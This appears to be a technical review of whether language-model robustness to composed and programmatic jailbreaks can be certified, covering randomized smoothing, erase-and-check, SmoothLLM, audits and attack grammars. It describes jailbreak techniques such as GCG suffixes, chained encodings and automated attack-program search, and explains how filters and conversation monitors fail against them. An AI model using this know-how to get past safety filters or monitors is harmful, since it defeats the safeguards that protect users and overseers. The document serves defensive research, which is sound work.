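# Whether robustness to composed and programmatic attacks can ever be certified

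## What it means to certify robustness

Research on certified robustness aims to prove that a machine-learning system keeps behaving correctly when someone tampers with its input. The field developed around image recognition, where tampering mostly means small changes to pixels. Someone attacking a language model may instead apply several transformations to a request, one after another (a composed attack), or write a program that builds the input from the request (a programmatic attack). Whether anyone can prove a guarantee against such attacks depends a good deal on what counts as a guarantee.

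### Classifiers, language models and jailbreaks

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered so that the classifier mislabels it. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, give the example of a stop sign picture that a classifier labels as a yield sign after a barely visible change. In symbols, the attacker adds a perturbation τ of size less than ε to an input x so that the classifier f gives f(x + τ) ≠ f(x).

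A language model takes a text prompt and produces a text response. Developers then give it safety training, after which it refuses most requests that break their policy. Many also add guardrails, which block or alter offending requests or responses. A common guardrail is a separate classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model.

A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its safety training or guardrails should prevent. *SoK* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) formalizes it as a transformation. The attacker starts from a harmful prompt P that the model would refuse, applies some function T, and sends T(P). The attack succeeds if a judge finds that the response fulfils the intent of P. The judge does not look at T(P), since T may have changed the wording beyond recognition. The definition puts no limit on T, and two transformations applied in sequence make another transformation,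 so a composed attack is also a jailbreak under this definition.

### The set, the property and the system

A certificate is a proof of a statement with this form:

> For every x′ in S(x), the output f(x′) has property P.

Let x be a starting input, f the system, and S(x) the perturbation set, which contains all the inputs the attacker may produce from x. P is the property to be proved. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) uses the example of a handwritten 7, stored as 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. S(x) might contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most 0.1, and P might be "the label is still 7". This set is infinite, so testing individual images can't cover it, and a proof has to handle the whole set at once. A single image in S(x) that gets another label refutes the claim that P holds for the whole set.

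Before proving anything, someone has to fix the set, the property and the system, and each choice can go wrong.

The set comes from the threat model, which states what an attacker may change and know, and what resources they may use. For images, researchers usually take all inputs within some distance of x, and the certified radius is the largest distance for which they can prove the property. Text has no such obvious measure of distance, and Delattre and Cao list the lack of a clear notion of a "small" change to a prompt among the obstacles to certification. Inserting one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a translation can change every word and still preserve the meaning.

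A threat model also specifies whether the attacker can inspect the system's internals (white-box access) or only send queries (black-box access), and how much computing power the attacker has. These details don't affect a certificate of the form above. If the certificate is correct, S(x) contains no bad input, so a successful attack must use an input outside S(x), whatever the attacker knows and however long they search. This holds even for an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack against it.

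The property researchers prove is only that the label does not change, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Albarghouthi thinks that specifying a property is harder than verifying it. Proving that the label stays the same makes sense only while every input in S(x) deserves the same label. With prompts this can fail quickly, and a filter is then right to change its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that twenty added tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) can make a harmful request harmless, for instance by asking for a refusal and an explanation of the danger.

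One can instead require that the response not fulfil the harmful request, but then somebody has to decide what counts as fulfilling it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion people care about, such as an expert's ruling on whether a response violates policy, from the judge that stands in for it in an experiment, often another language model. A proof about the judge's verdicts applies to that criterion only to the extent that the two agree.

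A proof can also fail to cover the system as deployed. Verification tools treat a network as a function on real numbers, but computers run it with rounded numbers, so the order of operations matters. In double-precision arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 from left to right, and as 1 if the subtraction comes first. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that such differences in the computing environment switch on, and all the verification tools they tested failed to bound what the deployed networks did. A language-model product has many more parts that can vary, including its standing instructions, sampling settings and filters. Changing any of them creates a different system, which the old proof may not cover.

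### Checkers that answer "unknown"

A verifier is a program that takes a set, a property and a system and returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "true", and complete if the verifier returns "true" whenever the property holds.

Albarghouthi gives an example of a tiny network for which a sound verifier fails to prove a true property. The network takes a number x, computes −x, and adds the two, so its output is always 0. Here x ranges from 0 to 1, and the property is "the output is at most 0.5". One simple kind of verifier keeps only a lower and upper bound at each step. It records that x lies in [0, 1] and −x lies in [−1, 0], and concludes that the sum lies in [−1, 1]. This interval contains the true output, 0, and the method is sound because its intervals never leave out a possible value. But the interval extends above 0.5, so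 the verifier returns "unknown" even though the property holds. The interval is too wide because the bounds don't record that both numbers come from the same x.

Splitting the input range takes more computation but can fix some of this. If the range of x is cut in half, the same calculation gives [−0.5, 0.5] on each half, which is enough to return "true". Many verifiers for real networks split problems in the same way, a method called branch-and-bound. But if the property were "the output is exactly 0", no finite number of cuts would be enough, because the calculation would still give an interval of some width around 0 on every piece.

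Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Completeness alone is also easy. Szász and colleagues point out that a program that searches for counterexamples and returns "true" when it finds none is complete, because it will find none if none exist, but it is not sound, because the search may have missed one. Achieving both is computationally hard. *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness for neural networks (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), reports that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the running time can increase extremely fast as networks grow. Researchers who want proofs for larger networks therefore mostly accept sound methods that often return "unknown".

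### Bounds from above and below

Hunting for counterexamples and finding none is also how researchers evaluate most defences for language models. The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted harmful requests for which an attack works. What a defender would like to know is the worst-case robustness: the share of requests for which no input in the perturbation set breaks the system. Each successful attack removes a request from that share, and each certificate secures one. So, for a given collection of requests and an accurate judge,

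> share with a certificate ≤ worst-case robustness ≤ 1 − attack success rate.

A failed attack leaves the upper bound where it was and adds nothing to the lower one.

The upper bound can be very loose. Chen and colleagues tested versions of one attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, behind a filter that rejects text that looks statistically unnatural. They used 50 harmful requests and repeated each run three times. The full attack, with up to 500 search steps, succeeded on 99.3% of requests. With a limit of 100 steps, it succeeded on 88.0%. When they kept that limit but optimized the attack against the model alone, ignoring the filter, it succeeded on 8.0%. An evaluator who ran only that last version could have reported 92% robustness for a system whose worst-case robustness on those requests was close to zero.

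Other defences have the same problem. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Defences that alter the input at random before the model reads it are harder to assess. Three of these appeared between 62% and 88% robust to the attack by Chen and colleagues, depending on the model and the defence. They do not believe those figures, because the twenty tokens the attacker could add should have been enough, and the randomness may have hindered the search for a successful attack. They therefore also calculated a lower bound on robustness using randomised smoothing, which derives a proof from how a system behaves on average under random changes. For a detector of harmful requests built on OpenAI's GPT-4o,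 the average certified radius, or number of token changes the proof covers, was 2.02. For one built on Llama-3-8B, with the attacker confined to a suffix, it was 6.41. Even the larger radius covers only about six token changes, while the attack can try twenty. The true robustness of such defences between those two limits is unknown.

### Estimates and stamps of conformity

A very low attack success rate, even from a very large test, is a statistical estimate rather than a certificate. Chouldechova and colleagues treat it as a measurement of a probability that is well defined only once the tester has stated the success criterion, the distribution of harmful requests and the conditions on the attacker. The number of attempts also matters, because an attack that counts as successful if any of fifty attempts works will score higher than the same attack with one attempt. If a system passes all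 3,000 cases drawn independently from some distribution, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.1%. That bound does not apply to an attacker who searches for the remaining failures instead of drawing cases from the tester's distribution.

Some mathematical certificates also carry a probability, but with a different meaning. In what Li and colleagues call probabilistic verification, a figure such as 99.9% means that the verifier's random sampling has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a false certificate. The certified statement still covers every input in the set.

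In commerce and law, "certified" has another meaning. ISO's *Conformity assessment* defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. Those requirements can be tests, documents or procedures, and need not include a proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, the EU's AI Act calls for an "appropriate level" of robustness in high-risk systems and for measures against adversarial examples. The Commission's *Article 44* says certificates under the Act last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, unless a reassessment extends them.

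A private scheme for AI agents called AIUC-1 works in a similar way. *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, by Limebear, an employee of the voice company ElevenLabs, describes how the company obtained the certificate after 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. The certificate is valid for 12 months, with new tests every quarter. An expiry date is sensible because attackers keep inventing attacks that the old tests did not include. A theorem about a fixed network, set and property does not expire, though it may no longer apply once the developer updates the network.

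### Four readings of the question

With these distinctions in hand, "can robustness to composed and programmatic attacks be certified?" turns out to be at least four questions.

Certifying robustness can mean guaranteeing it against one declared set of attacks. Someone specifies the set, perhaps as a list of encodings or an attack grammar (basic transformations with rules for combining them), and proves that no input from it breaks the system. The guarantee does not cover attacks left out of the set, including any that its author did not think of.

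**A guarantee for all attacks of bounded length** covers every input of up to n tokens, or every way of adding up to n tokens to a given request, regardless of what program produced the input. This set is finite, so in principle one could check it item by item. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences of twenty tokens, so any practical proof has to avoid checking them individually.

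**A guarantee for all attacks** sets no limit on the length, format or number of messages, but it must still specify what access the attacker has. Xu and colleagues, for example, exclude attackers who can retrain the model or dictate the opening of its response. Cryptographers have a version of this guarantee that covers attackers instead of inputs. Nasr and colleagues explain that formal security definitions usually cover all attackers within some computational limit. Such a guarantee could hold even if bad inputs exist, provided that no attacker within the limit can find them.

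Under a **guarantee about the probability of failure**, the system may fail, but with at most some small probability over a stated distribution of inputs or attacks.

A guarantee against all inputs would also cover the bounded and declared sets, but proving that guarantee impossible would not rule out the narrower ones. A proof that some attack always gets past a filter would rule out the unlimited guarantee, but it would not show whether that attack fits within n tokens or belongs to a declared grammar. A system with a known jailbreak can also still meet a bound on its probability of failure. The same system may therefore be certifiable in one sense but not in another.

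## How guarantees are proved for small changes to an input

The robustness proofs that work for large models mostly cover small changes to one known input. Most of them rely on randomised smoothing, which Chen and colleagues used for their lower bounds. Researchers developed the method for photographs and later adapted it to prompts. Some of the adapted versions also assume that the attack has a certain form, which jailbreaks written in fluent prose tend not to have.

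### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoided the difficulty of verifying a large network by leaving the network alone and building a second classifier on top of it. Their proof is about the second classifier, and it assumes nothing about the inside of the network. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image x. To every pixel of every copy, add a random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
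2. Let the original network f label each copy. The smoothed classifier g returns whichever label f gives most often.
3. From the vote counts, calculate a lower bound pA on the true share of the winning label and an upper bound pB on the share of any other label. Nobody can compute these shares exactly for a neural network, so the bounds hold with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. Convert the two bounds into a certified radius:

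> R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Since 99% of the area under the curve lies below 2.326, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues note that a distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels.

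The proof is easiest to see with two labels, A and B. Adding noise to x produces a cloud of images centred on x, and f labels at least a share pA of that cloud as A. An attacker who changes the image by δ moves the centre of the cloud to x + δ. How many A votes can this cost? The votes don't reveal where in the cloud the B images lie, so the proof has to assume the worst arrangement. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and B on the far side. For the near side to contain a share pA of the original cloud, the boundary must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the move, the share of A votes is

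> Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − |δ|/σ),

which stays above one half as long as |δ| is less than σΦ⁻¹(pA). This is the same as the general formula when pB = 1 − pA. It is also the best possible result from this information. For any change longer than R, there is some classifier that fits the same two bounds and gives a different answer.

More votes increase the certified radius only a little. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, the lower bound on pA at 99.9% confidence is 0.9931, which gives a radius of 1.23 when σ is 0.5. With 100,000 unanimous votes, the radius is 1.91. Certifying much larger changes requires more noise, which causes the network to make more mistakes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of images correctly, and 49% had a correct label certified at radius 0.5. With σ = 1.0, it labelled 44% correctly,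 and 12% had a correct label certified at radius 3.0. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the 49% to 56% by training on adversarial examples.

A radius measured in pixels guarantees little about most transformations. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes nearly every pixel, so the result can lie far outside the radius even though the picture looks almost the same. For rotations, researchers certify a range of angles instead.

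### From pixels to tokens

A number can't be added to a word, so the noise for text has to consist of random edits, such as hiding tokens or replacing them with random ones. The distance between two prompts is usually the number of positions at which their tokens differ. This distance covers only substitutions. Inserting or deleting a token shifts everything after it, and the certificates of Chen and colleagues don't cover these edits.

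Hiding tokens gives the simplest certificate. Suppose a detector gives each prompt a harm score between 0 and 1, and the noise hides each token with probability β. An attacker replaces d tokens. With probability βᵈ, the noise hides all d of them, and the detector then sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. The attack can make a difference only in the remaining cases, so the average score after the attack is at least

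> pA − (1 − βᵈ),

where pA is the average score before it. With a quarter of the tokens hidden, the guaranteed score falls to 0.25 at best after a single replacement. A detector that raises the alarm at a score of one half would get no certificate at all.

Chen and colleagues get around this by setting the alarm threshold at only 0.000046. If the detector answers only yes or no, the smoothed version flags a prompt when about one in 22,000 noisy copies looks harmful. Even with this threshold and a perfect score before the attack, the formula allows at most seven replacements at β = 0.25 and four at β = 0.1. In one of their experiments, the average radii were 6.57 and 3.87, close to these limits.

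The proof is harder when the noise replaces tokens with random ones, because noisy copies of the original and attacked prompts can coincide in many ways. As with images, the proof uses the worst detector that fits the observed score. Each possible noisy text has one probability of arising from the original prompt and another of arising from the attacked prompt. The worst detector flags a set of texts whose total probability is pA under the original prompt and as small as possible under the attacked prompt.

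This is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of fixed capacity with items of the lowest total value. When the detector may give fractional scores, the solution is to sort the texts by the ratio of the second probability to the first and add them, lowest ratio first, until the bag is full. For bell-curve noise on images, this method gives the flat boundary of Cohen and colleagues.

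Chen and colleagues certified detectors on 50 harmful requests, using a million noisy copies of each, with 99% confidence per request. The average of 2.02 tokens for the GPT-4o detector comes from applying noise to the whole prompt. For the Llama-3-8B detector, they added twenty repetitions of a padding string to the end of the request and applied noise to everything after the request's first ten tokens. The 6.41 for that detector counts token replacements anywhere in the noisy region, not the length of a suffix that an attacker may append.

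For short requests, these small radii could hardly be larger. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens an attacker can change in each request before its harmful meaning may disappear, and the average was 2.12. The method falls short on longer text. When they repeated each request five times, the estimate rose to 14.60, but the certified radius for the Llama-3-8B detector reached only 6.62. The noise alters important and unimportant words alike, so adding enough to cover a long attack also destroys the evidence of harm.

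The certificates also depend heavily on the low alarm threshold. In six configurations that Chen and colleagues tested, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average radius to zero. They chose 0.000046 by testing harmless prompts, but have no independent estimate of how many false alarms it would cause in use. A deployed detector would need tens of thousands of noisy copies of each prompt to pick up a rate that low.

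### Erasing the attack

A much simpler proof works if the attacker only adds text. *Certifying LLM Safety Against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) starts with an ordinary filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Its erase-and-check procedure runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

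Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. At some point the procedure erases exactly as many tokens as the attacker added. This leaves P, which the filter flags regardless of what the suffix contained.

The share of harmful requests with a certificate therefore equals the filter's accuracy on those requests without any attack. Kumar and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 as the filter. It flagged 92% of 520 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, so 92% have a certificate against suffixes of up to 20 tokens. The figure would be the same for suffixes of 200 tokens, but the filter would have to check more versions of each prompt, which takes longer and gives it more chances to flag a safe prompt by mistake. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the procedure passed 94% of safe prompts. A small classifier trained for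 the task certified 100% of harmful requests and passed 98% of safe ones. The figures for safe prompts are test results, not proven guarantees. They matter because a filter that flagged everything would also certify 100% of harmful requests.

Erase-and-check does better than voting here because it flags a prompt as harmful if even one shortened version is flagged. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened prompts could never certify a suffix longer than half of d. Image recognition can't rely on a single dissenting vote, since an attacker may want to change any label to any other. With jailbreaks, hardly anyone wants to make a safe request look harmful, so the guarantee only has to cover harmful requests disguised as safe ones.

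The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker can put the extra tokens somewhere other than the end. For a 40-token prompt with up to 20 added tokens, a suffix requires 21 checks. A single block placed anywhere in the prompt requires about 600, and freely scattered tokens require more than 600 billion. When Kumar and colleagues tested the scattered case, they limited it to three added tokens.

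In all these cases, though, the attacker has to leave every token of the original request in place. The theorem doesn't apply after even a single transformation, such as translating or encoding the request, because erasing tokens can't recover the original.

### When the guarantee depends on the attack

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used noise and voting to protect the language model itself. The method relies on some attacks being brittle. GCG, an automated search, finds strings of odd-looking characters that break a model's safety training when added to a request. Randomly altering a tenth of the characters in such a string could reduce the attack success rate to below 1%.

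SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and sends the copies to the model. A judge decides which responses are jailbreaks. If more than half are, SmoothLLM returns one of them; otherwise it returns one of the others.

Cohen and colleagues start from a clean input and prove how far an attacker can move it. Robey and colleagues start from the attack and assume that it is brittle. They call a suffix k-unstable if it stops working exactly when at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that a randomly altered copy no longer produces a jailbreak. The probability that the defence succeeds is then the chance that at least half the copies are harmless:

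> Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. Under the assumption, α is the chance that at least k of the random changes fall within the suffix, which is a simple counting problem.

Robey and colleagues themselves call k-instability a simplifying assumption, and later measurements show that it isn't quite true. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered attack strings aimed at two models with 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined gradually as they changed more characters, and it did not drop to zero at any particular point. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, the curve that fits best is

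> success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013,

so about 1.3% of attacks would survive however many characters changed. They therefore replace the assumption with a weaker one: once at least k characters of the suffix have changed, the attack still works with probability at most ε. On the fitted curve, six changes are enough for ε = 0.05.

In one example, a prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM alters 24 characters in each copy. The chance that at least six of these altered characters fall in the suffix is about 97.8%. Multiplying by 0.95 gives α of at least 0.929, and with ten copies the defence succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. But if the attack can still work after 24 characters are changed, the original formula gives α = 0 and the defence's guaranteed success rate is zero.

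The guarantee therefore depends on k and ε, which describe the attack that the attacker chooses. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate both from attacks they have seen and assume the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. They report that PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language, would need a larger k than GCG. The theorem doesn't prevent anyone from looking for an attack with an even larger k.

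This kind of noise can also give a guarantee without any assumptions about the attack, but the guarantee is much weaker. Chen and colleagues applied their knapsack method to a harm detector with SmoothLLM's random character changes. The average certified radius for GPT-4o was 3.84 characters, which is shorter than many words.

### Smoothing defences from 2026

Three papers from 2026 try to improve on smoothing. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the largest radii of the three in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their method shows the model a random subset of the tokens in the user's message, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. They also train the model to recognise harmful requests when words are missing. The attacker may replace tokens in the message but can't change the surrounding template. With 70% of tokens visible,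 they report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens against GCG.

Their proof does not support that figure. Let ρ be the probability that a random subset contains none of the replaced tokens. The theorem requires the gap between the vote shares of the top two labels to exceed 1 − 2ρ, but the steps of the proof lead to 2 − 2ρ. When 70% of tokens are visible, ρ is 0.3 for a single replaced token, so the gap would have to exceed 1.4, and a gap between two shares can't exceed 1. No certificate is possible here because the replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, and if the model misjudges all of those, the attacker wins the vote. The training may still be useful. In tests it reduced GCG's success rate from 84.2% to 1.2%, but that was measured against known attacks.

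Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, deal with a different weakness of SmoothLLM, which is that models may behave unpredictably when a prompt is full of typing errors. After damaging each copy, they repair it, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing it, and only then send it to the model. Their theorem concerns the vote. If the model refuses each copy with probability at least

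> 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N),

then the majority refuses with probability at least 1 − ε. For ten copies and ε = 0.05, each copy needs a refusal probability of about 0.89; for 100 copies, 0.62 is enough. This is a correct statement about voting, but it leaves open whether the model refuses that often. To link the refusal probability to the amount of damage, Lin and colleagues assume that it rises at least in proportion to the share of the prompt they alter. They do not prove this for any set of attacks.

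The third paper, *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* (ICML), accounts for some token replacements being bigger than others. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings often have similar embeddings. The method combines random subsets of tokens with bell-curve noise on the embeddings, so its certificate depends on both how many tokens are replaced and how far their embeddings move. To cover suffixes, it adds dummy tokens to the prompt in advance and treats the suffix as a replacement for them. This fixes the total length, so the threat model excludes attackers who write a longer prompt.

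### Testing the conditions

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) audited six defences to test whether real jailbreaks meet the conditions these defences need. They used 100 prompts, which they gathered from more than 40 public sources or wrote themselves. All were semantic attacks, which they define as fluent text with no short passage whose removal would disarm it. They ran the attacks on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The classifier Llama Guard 3 classified the responses, and people checked a sample.

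Before looking at the results, the researchers wrote down the condition each defence relies on and the pattern they would expect if the attacks violated it. For SmoothLLM, they predicted that most randomly edited copies of the attack would still work, so the vote would reproduce the model's usual answer. For erase-and-check, they predicted that the filter would give the same verdict on every shortened version of the prompt, however much was erased.

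The results for the five defences they tested on single prompts were:

| Defence | What has to be true of the attack | Mean attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.33% |
| SmoothLLM | A few changed characters break it | 15.17% |
| Erase-and-check | It sits at the end of the prompt | 13.16% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | Hiding words and having a model refill them removes it | 10.66% |
| Semantic smoothing | Paraphrasing breaks it | 16.00% |
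| Perplexity filter | Its wording is statistically unusual | 11.53% |

Only SmoothLLM and erase-and-check are backed by theorems about jailbreaks, and both predictions came true. The attack success rate under erase-and-check was 13.16% whether Pratap and colleagues erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. The 50% setting removed 198 tokens on average but caught no additional attacks. In all 1,800 records, the filter classified every version of the prompt the same way.

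The sixth defence was a monitor that watches a whole conversation, which they tested on attacks spread over four messages. They gave it a stopping rule that is provably optimal if the suspicion score rises once an attack begins. In these conversations the score mostly didn't rise, and the monitor raised the alarm in only 12% of the 2,526 successful attacks.

The theorems remain true, but they don't apply to these attacks. When the harmful intent runs through an entire story, cutting off the end leaves a shorter story with the same intent, and changing a few characters of text doesn't alter the request.

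The audit is less conclusive about how much the defences help. Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. For that pair, the mean attack success rate was 40% without a defence, 43.5% with SmoothLLM and 31.5% with erase-and-check. The improvement under erase-and-check could be real or due to chance.

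Some of the variation also looks like experimental noise. DeepSeek-R1 refused every prompt when undefended, yet 11% of attacks succeeded under erase-and-check. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it shouldn't cause jailbreaks, and the likely explanation is random variation between runs or some detail of the set-up. Noise might also explain why SmoothLLM appeared to make Phi-4 less safe, so that claim needs more evidence. The attack success rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38% (p ≈ 0.03), but this was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for multiple comparisons.

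The attacks were also not adapted to the defences, so the measured success rates are lower limits on what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

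## Attacks built by composing transformations

Erase-and-check and smoothing give no useful guarantee once an attacker translates or encodes the whole request. An attacker can also apply several such transformations in sequence. Any proof about these attacks has to start with a description of the set of inputs they can produce.

### Chains, grammars and programs

Suppose an attacker has a list of basic transformations T₁, …, Tₘ, each of which turns one text into another. A chain applies some of them in sequence, and may use the same one more than once. For example, a chain of three steps turns a request x into

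> T₃(T₂(T₁(x))),

where T₁ acts first. Sending this text to the model is a composed attack. An attack grammar consists of the list and the rules for combining its members, such as "at most three steps". The perturbation set S(x) then contains every text that an allowed chain can produce from x.

A harmless toy grammar shows how such sets behave. It has three transformations:

- Swap exchanges the letters e and o wherever they occur.
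- Reverse puts the words in the opposite order.
- Fill inserts the word "please" at the beginning.

Applied to "open the window", they give "epon tho windew", "window the open" and "please open the window".

The order of the steps can matter. Reverse followed by Fill gives "please window the open", while Fill followed by Reverse gives "window the open please". Swap and Reverse give "windew tho epon" in either order. Applying Swap twice, or Reverse twice, restores the original. But Reverse, Fill, Reverse gives "open the window please", so two reversals don't necessarily cancel if another step comes between them.

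This grammar allows 39 chains of one to three steps, which produce only 23 different texts, including the original sentence. Without a limit on the number of steps, there would be infinitely many texts, because Fill can keep adding words forever.

The transformations in real attacks are more varied. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, uses 21, in three groups: fixed templates that wrap the request, rewrites by a language model, and mechanical operations on the text. Attackers also commonly combine techniques. Most of the attack conversations that *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses used more than one.

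A programmatic attack, which is more general than a chain, uses a program to build the input from the request. The program may inspect the request, repeat steps, draw random numbers or call another language model. If a step is random, a certificate has to cover every text the step could produce, however unlikely.

### Attacks as programs that a computer can search

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a small formal language for writing attacks. Each attack is a Python expression that joins ready-made transformations, most of which have settings the attacker can choose. One transformation adds any chosen text before or after the request, and another runs any Python function on the request. The language can therefore express any transformation of text that a computer can carry out.

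Once attacks are written as programs, a computer can generate and test them automatically. In each round, the system gives an auxiliary language model 15 example programs, and the model generates 20 new ones. The system tries each valid program on five harmful requests, and another model judges the responses. Programs that score above average join the pool from which the system draws its next examples. In the most efficient version, the system favours high-scoring examples but chooses more randomly in early rounds, so that it doesn't settle on one type of attack too soon.

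This search produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40%. The estimates are rough because each program was tested with only five requests, so 40% means two successes. The targets were models from 2024 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the success rates are weak evidence about current models.

With ready-made transformations available, the 20 best programs reached an average success rate above 80% against GPT-4o within ten rounds. When Doumbouya and colleagues allowed only the two general transformations, the average was still below 70% after 80 rounds. The ready-made transformations made good attacks easier to find, but both versions of the language can express the same attacks, so a certificate would have to cover the same inputs in either case.

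### Transformations that can be undone

Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, uses a narrower class of transformations. Each one is deterministic and has an inverse f⁻¹ that recovers the original text:

> f⁻¹(f(s)) = s for every text s,

ignoring trivial differences such as capital letters. A chain of invertible steps is also invertible. To undo it, one undoes the last step first:

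> if g(s) = f₃(f₂(f₁(s))), then g⁻¹(t) = f₁⁻¹(f₂⁻¹(f₃⁻¹(t))).

All three steps of the toy grammar have inverses. Swap and Reverse each undo themselves, and deleting the first word undoes Fill. Applying Fill, Swap and Reverse in that order to "open the window" gives "windew tho epon ploaso". Reversing the words, swapping the letters and deleting the first word recovers the original sentence.

An invertible chain of transformations preserves a request's content because two different texts never have the same encoding, so anyone who knows the chain can recover the request exactly. A summary cannot be inverted because many texts can share it, and it may omit the detail the attacker wanted. Invertible encodings also preserve the content of responses, which is one reason output filters have provable limits.

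A model may still fail to decode a text that is decodable in principle. If it undid each step correctly 90% of the time, it would get through six steps only 53% of the time. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the safety organisation FAR.AI, allowed at most one encoding or similar transformation per attack, because chaining them tended to produce prompts that the models couldn't read. This protection comes from the model's limited ability, so it may weaken as models improve.

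### Counting the attacks

Huang's library contains 20 transformations, which give 20 chains of length one, 20² = 400 of length two and 20³ = 8,000 of length three, or 8,420 in total. Allowing up to six steps raises the total to 67,368,420. These are upper limits on the number of different inputs, because some chains cancel or duplicate others and Huang excludes some orders that make no sense.

If a system always gives the same answer to the same input, someone could run all 8,420 chains in the smaller set on one request and judge every response. If none succeeded, and the judge made no mistakes, this would prove that the system resists every chain in the set for that request. At one second per chain, the larger set would take just over two years per request on a single machine.

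Timm and colleagues used a larger grammar of 67 techniques. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 are optional additions such as a persona for the model, 17 transform the text or turn it into another medium, and 6 are scripted follow-up messages. Since each addition can be present or absent, the additions alone allow 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations. After excluding invalid combinations, Timm and colleagues counted more than 10⁸ attacks.

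All these counts are for steps with fixed settings. If Swap could use any rearrangement of the 26 letters instead of a fixed table, that single step would have about 4 × 10²⁶ versions. A language model used as a step could in principle output any text up to its length limit. For any text, the language of Doumbouya and colleagues can express a program that ignores the request and prints that text. The perturbation set then contains every possible input, so the number of chains is of no use to a certifier.

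### Whether combining makes attacks stronger

In early results from Doumbouya and colleagues, the average success rate of 10,460 generated attacks rose with the number of steps. The extra steps may not be the reason, because the search that generated the attacks kept building on whatever had worked before.

Huang's results suggest that the number of different attempts matters more than the length of the chain. A single random chain rarely succeeded, but with 25 random chains per request, at least one succeeded on 84% to 91% of requests, depending on the model. Trying each of the 20 basic transformations once, without chaining them, did about as well with a similar number of attempts. The five targets were 2024 versions of Claude and GPT-4o, so these figures are also dated.

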